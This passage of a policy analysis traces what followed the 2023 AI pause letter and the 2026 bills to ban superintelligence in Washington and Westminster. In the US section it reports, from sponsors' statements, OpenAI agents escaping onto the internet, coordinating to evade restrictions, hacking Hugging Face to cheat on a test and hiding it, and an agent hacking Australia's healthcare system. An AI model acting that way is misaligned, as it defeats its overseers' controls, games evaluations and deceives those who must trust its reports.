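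Congress was still discussing AI when the six months ran out in September. The Senate held two hearings on AI on 12 September, and the next day its majority leader, Chuck Schumer, hosted the first of a series of "AI Insight Forums", according to Miller (2023) in *Transcript*. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published that month, Marcus wrote that there had been "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities", but no new laws.

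### The measures that followed

By the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre could welcome a "flurry of regulatory activity" in Europe, the United States and Britain, though he complained that the most powerful systems were still largely ungoverned. None of the measures included a pause, and it is unclear for each whether officials would have done much the same without the letter.

**The EU's rules for general-purpose models** have the best-documented connection to the letter. Twelve members of the European Parliament wrote about the letter, promised rules for foundation models, and then helped deliver them. In June 2023, the Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a version of the AI Act that included such rules.

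But the AI Act had been in draft for nearly two years when they wrote, as The Next Web pointed out at the time. The EU's national governments had already added provisions on general-purpose AI to their own version in December 2022. A separate group of AI experts had just asked the EU to widen the law (SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023)). The Future of Life Institute had also been lobbying for broader coverage long before its letter. Mark Brakel, its director of policy, told Hurst that it had wanted the AI Act to cover GPT-type systems since the first proposal, when the current model was GPT-3. The Institute may therefore deserve more credit for its lobbying than for the letter.

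The twelve members wrote that the public's new access to powerful AI, and the technology's rapid improvement over the previous year, had made them reconsider the draft. They mentioned the open letter only after that. The letter probably strengthened their position, but they were already working on the problem.

The letter had less influence on the American measures. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. In October, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations and share their safety test results. No known model had needed that much computation at the time.

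There is overlap with the letter, which had asked for audits, watermarking and oversight of computing power, but these were familiar ideas and the White House had been working on AI policy since before the letter. Matheny had recommended the reporting requirement to the Senate in April, at the hearing where he rejected a pause. The administration may not have got the idea from him, but his testimony shows that it was circulating among specialists who opposed the letter's main demand.

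**The Bletchley summit** of November 2023 brought governments and AI companies together in England to discuss the most advanced models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration promising to cooperate on safety. In April, the twelve members of the European Parliament had asked Biden and von der Leyen to convene a world summit, among other things, but the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened this one.

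Sunak's government announced the summit on 7 June. Eight days earlier, the Center for AI Safety had published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed the call for a pause. The statement contained no policy demand, so they could agree that the risk was serious without promising to stop anything. It is at least as likely as the letter to have influenced the summit, partly because its signatories included people Sunak wanted to attract to Britain.

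British ministers showed no wish to slow the industry down. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the Commons that the summit was "a turning point in our history" and then boasted of a 688% increase in AI companies setting up in the country (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023)). After the summit, the government told a parliamentary committee that it had not legislated because no country had "a full handle" on the risks, new models would arrive within six months, and a law takes about a year (UK Parliament). The signatories of the 2023 letter had also argued that AI was moving faster than governments, but they concluded that the laboratories should wait for governments to catch up.

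**The safety institutes** used public money to test models, which matches the letter's request for safety research funding. Britain's institute grew out of a foundation model taskforce that the government had announced in March 2023, before the letter. The United States announced its institute during the Bletchley summit.

In August 2024, California's Assembly passed Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic senator Scott Wiener, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse. Wiener called his approach "light touch", and he had weakened the bill at Anthropic's suggestion by limiting the state attorney general's power to sue and narrowing the role of a new regulator. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported that Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, supported the bill. An opponent complained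 that it would hamstring the state's leading industry "over a theoretical scenario". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. A year later he signed a narrower law by Wiener, Senate Bill 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

| Measure | What became of it by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Law since August 2024. Duties on developers began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document their models, and those with the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks |
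| US companies' voluntary commitments | Never binding. Sixteen companies made related promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 |
| US executive order | President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025 |
| Bletchley summit | Later summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with less emphasis on safety in the last two |
| UK safety institute | Renamed itself the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and still tests advanced models |
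| US safety institute | The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
| California's Senate Bill 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024. The narrower Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025 |

Of the measures governments adopted in 2023 and 2024, only the EU's rules put lasting legal duties on the developers of the most powerful models. The executive order was the quickest way for an American president to act because it didn't need Congress's approval, which also made it the quickest for his successor to undo.

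### Did the letter start the debate?

The Future of Life Institute claimed in September 2023 that its letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It listed the stronger AI Act, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House as developments since the letter.

Governments were already working on AI before the letter appeared. Peters had held his hearing on AI's risks earlier that month, the proposed AI Act was nearly two years old, and UNESCO's member states had agreed on their recommendation in 2021. The fact that other government action followed the letter doesn't show that the letter caused it. ChatGPT had reached the public in November 2022, and GPT-4 came out about two weeks before the letter. When he opened the April hearing, Manchin said the "seeming overnight success" of systems like ChatGPT had strengthened the senators' belief in AI's importance.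 Those products would have pushed governments to act even without the letter, which was itself partly a response to them.

The letter gave legislators a specific proposal to react to, and within seven weeks it had come up in two Senate hearings, two British ministerial answers and the reply from Brussels. Brakel told Hurst that the Institute hadn't expected such a response. The demand for a pause may also have made licences and audits look moderate by comparison. This is plausible but nearly impossible to test, because OpenAI had its own reasons to propose licensing.

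Tegmark has said that he did not expect companies to stop. If the aim was to get attention, as he and Tallinn suggest, the laboratories' refusal hardly counts as a failure. But the letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, and no government did. Tegmark's remark also hurts campaigners, because officials have less reason to work out how to enforce a pause if its sponsors didn't think it would happen. Marcus had already told senators that he didn't mean the call for a pause literally.

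Some critics thought the attention did harm. AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that talk of future superhuman minds distracted from the damage companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and spreading biased or false material. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told TechTarget she feared that policymakers would stop asking how to make AI systems safe and ask only "how to make them stop".

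The hearing of May 2023 gives little support to either of the critics' fears. Just before he asked about the moratorium, Hawley listed AI's dangers as lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulation and damage to elections. Altman said towards the end that they had spent most of their time on current risks, and Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". The senators spent the session on agencies, licences and lawsuits rather than on how to stop AI. The critics have a better case against the Bletchley summit, which concentrated on the most advanced models and the possibility of losing control of them.

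Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, objected that the letter seemed to assume a need for "a fundamentally new governance regime". He told TechTarget that governments should upgrade the efforts already under way, which is more or less what happened in Europe.

The objection that a pause was unenforceable was harder to answer in 2023. Governments had no routine way to know who was training a large model, and no agreement with China that let either side check on the other. But Matheny, who made the objection most forcefully, also proposed some of the tools a pause would need: compulsory reports of large training runs, tracking of computing clusters, and controls inside the chips. These tools would have made a pause within the United States much easier to police, but they would not have got China to join. Seven months after the letter, Biden's executive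 order created a version of the reporting requirement, which lasted less than fifteen months.

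## How far has the ban on superintelligence got in Washington?

Congress has a bill to ban superintelligence, but no committee was known to have acted on it by early December 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September, eleven months after the Future of Life Institute published its statement calling for a ban. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so a hearing is now much more likely, but the bill has little chance of becoming law while President Trump, who opposes such restrictions, is in office.

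### From data centres to a ban

When the statement came out in October 2025, Washington was mainly arguing over whether to have fewer AI rules. The Republicans who controlled Congress had spent much of that year debating whether to stop states from regulating AI, and Trump renewed his call for such a law in the autumn, according to Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*.

At least one bill on the dangers of advanced AI was already before the Senate when the statement appeared. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, three weeks before the statement, so it can't have been a response. The bill deals with evaluating AI systems rather than banning them. Companies that broke its rules would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

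Sanders came to the idea of a ban gradually. He was already calling for a pause in December 2025, but at that time he stressed the danger of mass unemployment. Bowden reported that he complained to CNN that there had not been "one single word of serious discussion in Congress" about how much AI would change. In a Senate speech on 25 February, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), he called AI and robotics the start of "the most profound technological revolution in world history".

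In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the building of AI data centres. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, described this as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill would have slowed the growth of computing power, but companies could still have trained new models in the data centres they already had.

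By June, Sanders was quoting Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on the risk that AI could turn against humanity. He also complained that Congress had done nothing in the three years since Elon Musk and a thousand other experts signed the 2023 letter, according to Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world’s biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026).

Sanders's position partly fits the idea of "solutions looking for issues", which Kingdon borrowed from the garbage can model. Sanders had wanted to slow the industry for months before loss of control became his main argument. But the ban on superintelligence was new in September, and it addresses loss of control better than it addresses unemployment.

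Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. A well-known member of Congress is therefore unlikely to have introduced a ban bill earlier, though one from a more obscure member could have gone unnoticed.

### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its Astra model. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also stop work on other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. Some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere.

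The sponsors' main argument was that companies were already losing control of their systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes a July incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet and coordinated to get round the company's restrictions. One message that investigators recovered read "We should obey collective". According to Axios, the agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for a test they were taking, and had tried to hide their cheating.

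The July incident was what Kingdon calls a focusing event, and it confirmed a worry that Hinton, Bengio and others had been spreading for years. The 2023 letter followed no comparable event, only the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which many people had enjoyed using.

Sanders and Casar also cited the companies' own promises in support of the bill. Meta and OpenAI had each said that they would stop development if a system became too dangerous to handle safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's office argued that none of the three had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words", and that the bill would hold them to their promises. This was a clever argument for a pause, because a company that has promised to stop voluntarily can hardly call the idea absurd. The argument is weaker for the permanent ban, which none of the companies had promised.

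The complaint about broken promises was also harder to make by December. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then announced that the company was halting development of its most advanced models for fear of losing control of them. Supporters of the bill could reply that a company can end a voluntary halt at any time.

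Casar often compared AI with ordinary products, and said the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". Sanders later told the Senate that a health department would shut a restaurant whose food made people sick. These comparisons support the pause better than the ban, because a restaurant can reopen once it has cleaned its kitchen, but the bill lists no steps a company could take to make superintelligence legal.

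The sponsors' two press releases rely on scientists' warnings and the summer's incidents, and do not mention the 2025 statement. One is the announcement of 3 September. The other, from the day Sanders introduced the bill, appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. In 2023, by contrast, Bill Essayli copied most of his California resolution from the pause letter.

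Sanders knew some of the statement's signatories. He quoted Hinton and Bengio repeatedly, and in mid-September he attended a conference on AI with Steve Bannon, according to the Associated Press's report on the bill, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The statement may have helped make a ban respectable among the people he listened to, but he might have proposed one anyway after the events of July.

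The bill still counts as acting on the statement, because it adopts the statement's specific demand for a prohibition. It goes further than the statement by making the ban permanent rather than conditional. If scientists changed their minds, supporters of superintelligence would have to win a new vote in Congress to repeal the ban. The pause on other advanced AI, which ends once a regulator has written safety rules, is much closer to what the 2023 letter asked for.

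### Support inside and outside Congress

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who was among the original House backers, sits on two Oversight subcommittees but chairs neither.

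Casar leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organised left wing of the House Democrats, so he has a natural group of allies. He and Delia Ramirez of Illinois wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson asking for hearings with the heads of AI companies, and his office lists 17 other Democrats who signed the letter. These are probably the members most open to the bill, but asking for hearings is a much smaller commitment than supporting a ban on superintelligence.

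Ro Khanna of California, who signed Casar's letter, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards" when the sponsors presented their bill, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Khanna accepted that the danger was serious, but his statement that day did not call for a ban.

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", the Los Angeles Times reported. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the current path would most likely lead to an "existential catastrophe for humanity". He thought a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which sounds closer to the statement's conditional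 ban than to a permanent one.

These endorsements carry some weight because the employees were supporting a limit on their own industry. But Scholz made clear that he wasn't speaking for his employer, and the views of a few employees don't show what most of their colleagues think.

Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, also started a petition supporting the bill. Its *Congress* says that, according to top scientists, AI has a greater than 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Because an environmental group might be expected to care more about the water and electricity that data centres use, its support suggests that opponents of data centres and people who fear superintelligence can campaign together, even if they started from different complaints.

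### The president and the other opponents

On 22 September, the day before Sanders introduced the bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence" and that his government would not "rein it in", Common Dreams reported. He also called AI a race that the United States was winning against China, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call.

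Trump may not have meant superintelligence in the bill's sense. In the same speech he announced that official documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams, which is hostile to him, concluded that he didn't know the term already had a specific meaning. If so, he was promising to encourage AI in general and may never have considered a ban on systems that outperform all humans. He would presumably still oppose the bill, since its pause would stop much of the AI development he wants to encourage.

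The administration's formal policy, Executive Order 14409, also rejects "overly burdensome" regulation. It rules out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a new model, though it includes national security measures, according to The Standard. The Sanders and Casar bill would instead require companies to get a charter from the new department before building or selling advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An executive order binds federal agencies and cannot stop Congress from passing a law, but it gives a good idea of what the president would refuse to sign.

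Trump has been willing to ask companies to cooperate, but neither the order he signed in June nor the plans he announced in September would stop a company from building superintelligence. The order lets developers voluntarily share their models with the government before release, and the plans are for an "AI Force" and a senior official to lead federal policy, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

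As Speaker, Johnson had great influence over which bills the House considered. He wanted Congress to resist a moratorium and stressed the companies' responsibility, according to CBS News' *Abdul El-Sayed says public oversight needed on AI*. Like the pause's critics in 2023, he also feared that China would overtake the United States. Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, disagreed that Washington should leave the matter to companies. He joked to CBS that Johnson didn't have to worry about Congress acting because it never did, and said the federal government should play "a much bigger role", but he did not call for a ban.

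The fullest argument against the bill came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that Americans would lose medical advances, scientific discoveries and cheaper goods that more capable AI could bring. He said the benefits of advanced AI are already visible while many of the worst risks "remain speculative", so safety research should proceed alongside development. He also argued that China would keep developing AI, so the United States would fall behind without removing the danger.

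Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he shared the hope of "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call. Companies could keep offering many of the systems they already sell. But the bill would pause new training and changes to existing advanced models until a department that doesn't yet exist was fully staffed. Castro is right that this could delay useful products for years. A man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked Ansari to reconsider because AI research might save his life, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

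Castro's second objection is harder to judge. After the July incident, the risk that a leading company could lose control of its agents was no longer speculative, but the incident did not show that a more capable system would destroy or disempower humanity. Sanders applies the precautionary principle, replying that nobody should have to wait for that evidence. Castro assumes that developers will learn to control each generation of AI in time to build the next, which the statement's signatories doubt.

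The objection about China is strongest against the pause, because it would begin immediately, before any other country had agreed to stop. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, did not want a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

Criticism from the Alliance for Secure AI was more awkward for the sponsors, because the group shares their fear of superintelligence. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right", according to Roll Call. He did not explain which parts of the bill he found too drastic. Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. By declining to endorse a ban, the group gives politicians who agree about the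 danger an easy reason to do the same.

The large AI companies took a position between those of the sponsors and ITIF. Several of their leaders had asked for government rules, and by September Amodei and Altman were talking about slowing development. But OpenAI has proposed raising the permitted level of intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve, while Sanders wants a fixed limit, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* pointed out. The companies have strong reasons to prefer slower development to a ban, because their valuations depend partly on investors' hopes for much more powerful systems.

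### An election issue

The sponsors never expected the Republican Congress to pass their bill quickly. According to Common Dreams, they wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if the party won the November elections. Progressives hoped future presidential candidates would adopt it too. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now".

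Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a new AI regulator over the summer. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The next day, El-Sayed said his own plan did not go far enough, and he backed a pause in AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026).

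El-Sayed published a longer framework, "AI Under Control", on 13 October, three weeks before the election. It would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop more advanced versions of themselves, and create a cabinet-level agency with the power to inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown, according to Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'*. He also repeated his call for a pause. The framework overlaps with Casar's bill, which Casar had said was aimed at recursive self-improvement too. Banning one route to superintelligence is narrower than banning superintelligence, and perhaps easier to explain to voters. El-Sayed's framework doesn't count on the scale of uptake because he was a candidate, not yet an official.

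According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but this is poor evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence because the answer combines the two issues.

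The day after the vote, Ansari wrote on X that the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1" should be a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. Elon Musk shared her post with the comment "It's a Brave New World", which Tom's Hardware took as resistance. Her demand kept the bill in the news but did not add a supporter, since she had backed the bill from the start.

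Democratic leaders were less definite. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their committees' jurisdiction. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't said whether he wants one. These accounts by Lau and colleagues are about who would handle AI legislation, and they don't report that either leader has endorsed the ban.

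Other members pursued a milder aim. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues say wants to reduce AI's dangers "without sacrificing American leadership". Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting a bill on audits and incident reports. Members worried about AI will therefore have other proposals to support in January, some of them with Republican backing.

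### The speech of 2 December

Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on 2 December. A senator's use of the phrase has no legal effect, but it let him present the bill as urgent just before the new Congress. He plans to reintroduce the bill in January, Common Dreams and TechRadar reported.

He cited more evidence than he had in September. He mentioned recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and a failure lasting several days in a classified communications system at the National Security Agency. He also said that an OpenAI agent had hacked Australia's healthcare system, which he called the first known breach of a sovereign government by a rogue AI. These claims appear in Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Some of them concern AI that escaped its developers' control, which is the kind of danger a ban on superintelligence is meant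 to address. Others concern people who used AI to attack computers, and a ban would do little about criminals who use today's models.

The polls he quoted have a similar weakness. Sanders said that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities and that 81% think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*. He added that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to halt or limit data centre construction. But people may object to a data centre because of noise or higher electricity bills, and they can want stricter regulation without wanting a ban. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll would have been more relevant because it asked about superintelligence itself.

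Sanders stressed that he wasn't an expert and relied on people who were to describe the danger of extinction. He cited Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a few decades. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that he also quoted Anthropic's Evan Hubinger: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Sanders accepted that the experts might be wrong and that AI might "proceed safely for the betterment of humanity", but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

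### What divided government allows

Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire. Reintroducing the bill in the next Congress would keep the ban at "bill introduced" on the scale of uptake, which is already further than the 2023 pause got in Washington.

The ban was introduced as a bill without having had a committee hearing. Sanders only hosted a briefing for his colleagues with outside experts in September, and Casar's letter asked for hearings on AI companies rather than on the ban. Both versions of the bill went to Republican-controlled committees.

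Democrats will chair those committees from January. A sympathetic chair could hold a hearing on the bill or put it to a vote, and the president could not prevent either. Committee action is therefore the next stage the ban could realistically reach, if Sanders and Casar can persuade the new chairs to spend time on it. It would also show the sponsors how many Democrats outside the progressive wing support a ban, which they cannot learn from the election result.

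Enacting the bill would be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, the practice of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, both chambers would need a two-thirds majority to override him.

| Step | House votes needed if all members vote | Senate votes needed if all members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the bill by a simple majority | 218 | 51 |
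| End a filibuster | Does not apply | 60 |
| Override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Seats the Democrats will hold | At least 259 | 56 |

Even if every Democrat voted for the ban, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans to override a veto. The bill is unlikely to get that many while its best-known sponsors are two leading progressives. Bannon's interest in the subject shows that some people on the right share the sponsors' fear, but he has no vote in Congress.

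Congress can sometimes get a measure past a reluctant president by adding it to a bill he needs, such as the yearly defence bill. In November, members of both parties were trying to do this with limits on AI chip exports. A new cabinet department and a permanent ban are far larger additions, and Trump could threaten to veto the whole package. He could also change his mind, since he has already accepted that the government should see some models before release. Otherwise the ban will probably have to wait for a president willing to sign it, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

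## How far has the ban on superintelligence got in the UK Parliament?

The UK Parliament received a bill to ban superintelligence two weeks before the US Congress did, but by early December 2026 the bill was not known to have moved beyond its introduction. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament (MP) from Leeds, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September, and the government rejected it the same day. Since then the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has begun to describe the danger much as Sobel does, but he has not accepted a ban.

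### How the idea reached Parliament

Much of the pressure for a ban came from ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group founded and run by Andrea Miotti. ControlAI believes superintelligence could wipe out humanity and lobbies legislators in several countries to ban it.

In the first weeks after the 2025 statement, the government took superintelligence seriously but promised little. According to Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told an MP on 3 December that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that ministers had to consider the possibility. When MPs debated AI a week later, one speaker contrasted the new medicines AI was helping to design with a large cyberattack that Anthropic had just disclosed.

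The idea of a ban progressed further in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber. On 8 January, a peer who had first raised the subject there in his twenties urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Sobel's bill later included the last two requests.

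Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, raised the subject again on 26 January. The government answered that people still disagreed about what superintelligence meant and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Baroness Lloyd, the minister, would not speculate about future legislation. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, suggested a commission like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on human embryology in the 1980s, and Lloyd replied by describing the work of the AI Security Institute, according to Parallel Parliament.

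Three days later Hunt opened a debate on whether the government would propose an international moratorium. He wanted development to proceed "only in a safe and controllable manner", which is close to the wording of the 2025 statement. He argued that countries had agreed on nuclear and chemical weapons in equally difficult times. He also took up Harding's example of the 14-day limit on embryo research. Warnock had proposed it when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days, so nobody had to give up existing work. This is a good argument for legislating early, but a laboratory can easily tell when an embryo reaches 14 days, and there is no comparable measure of how close an AI model is to superintelligence.

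Parallel Parliament's record of the debate shows how far apart the peers were on the remedy, even though most of them accepted that the danger was serious:

- Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium with binding international regulation "our only hope", though he expected it to be very hard to enforce.
- The Bishop of Hereford also supported an international moratorium, until developers could build something like wisdom into machines and shut them down safely.
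- Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible while Donald Trump was president. She wanted companies to report their research to the government.
- Lord Tarassenko, who belongs to no party, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He asked for an ethics commission and a consultation on compulsory safety tests.
- Lord Stevenson, from Labour, asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence. He was more worried that Ofcom, the communications regulator, could not cope with the work it already had.

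Hunt thanked ControlAI for its support. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, also thanked the group and noted that this was the Lords' second debate on the subject within a month. Their thanks show that ControlAI helped some of the speakers, but not that it changed anyone's mind, since campaigners naturally offer help to people who already agree with them.

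The group's reach is hard to measure in other ways too. British ministers publish their meetings with outside organisations, but ordinary MPs and peers don't have to, so outsiders cannot easily check how many of them a campaign has briefed. Lists of supporters are easier to check if the names are public. In his article for The House, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel wrote of a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians behind ControlAI's campaign. Its members, who include Sobel, support "binding regulations on the most powerful AI", which need not include a ban.

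The government's position changed little in the first half of 2026. In February, Lord Leong told the Lords that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030, with large effects on the economy and national security, and he again pointed to the AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament). In July, shortly before Burnham's government took over, ministers were still promising a "regulation for growth" bill, which they presented as a way to seize AI's opportunities (Parallel Parliament).

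### Sobel's bill

Sobel had been asking for milder measures. In December 2025 he wrote an article titled *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*. He then worked with ControlAI on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

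He announced the ban over the summer, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. In an article for The House, he called the incident an "early warning shot" and argued that a superintelligent system would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. He quoted Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the government's AI Security Institute, who thought the best plan was not to build superintelligence yet. So the same incident prompted the bills in both London and Washington.

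ControlAI published a draft bill on 7 September, within two months of that incident and the day before Sobel spoke. It wrote the bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence in the UK, punishable by large fines or prison. The government could also monitor and restrict precursors, and would have to seek a worldwide ban. The draft defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do to national security, whereas the 2025 statement compares AI with human abilities.

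Sobel told the Commons that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. This argument rests on the alignment problem being unsolved. Sanders adopted it after spending months trying to slow the industry because of concerns about jobs and data centres.

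Sobel also presented the ban as a matter of sovereignty. He warned of a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and said that Britain needed to "take back control", the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union. A ban on a threat to national security may appeal to MPs who dislike regulating business. He also praised AI's benefits for science and medicine. Unlike the American bill, his would not pause other advanced AI, so it would constrain companies less, at least until the government decides which precursors to restrict.

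In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti described the bill as the world's first to prohibit superintelligence and said it had cross-party support. He cited the 2025 statement as a sign of momentum towards an international ban, which Sanders and Casar had not done in their press releases. The bill counts as uptake of the statement because it adopts the statement's specific demand, even if the statement may not have inspired ControlAI's campaign.

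### What a private member's bill can do

A private member's bill comes from an MP or peer who is not a minister. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, and these bills compete for a few Fridays each year. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech for a new law when the chamber is usually busy. UK Parliament (2026) lists his motion straight after ministerial statements on the Middle East and online safety. If the House gives permission, the bill has its first reading, a formality without debate.

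Sobel's bill was set to have its second reading, the first proper debate on a bill, on 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth of 28 private members' bills for that day. MPs can get a bill onto such a list with very little effort, and one Conservative MP, the member for Christchurch, was responsible for 13 of the others, including one to privatise the BBC.

Debate on these Fridays runs from 9.30am to 2.30pm, and the first few bills often take up all of that time. Sobel's bill had eleven others ahead of it, so it would not normally have been reached, and no debate or vote on it is known to have taken place that day.

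A bill that the House doesn't reach can still pass its second reading if nobody objects, but a single MP can prevent this by calling out "Object". On 4 July 2025, members did this to one bill after another, including one on the safety of multi-storey car parks (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The House gave each bill a new date. A car park bill with the same title was twenty-fifth on the list on 13 November 2026. A ban that ministers oppose would almost certainly meet an objection too.

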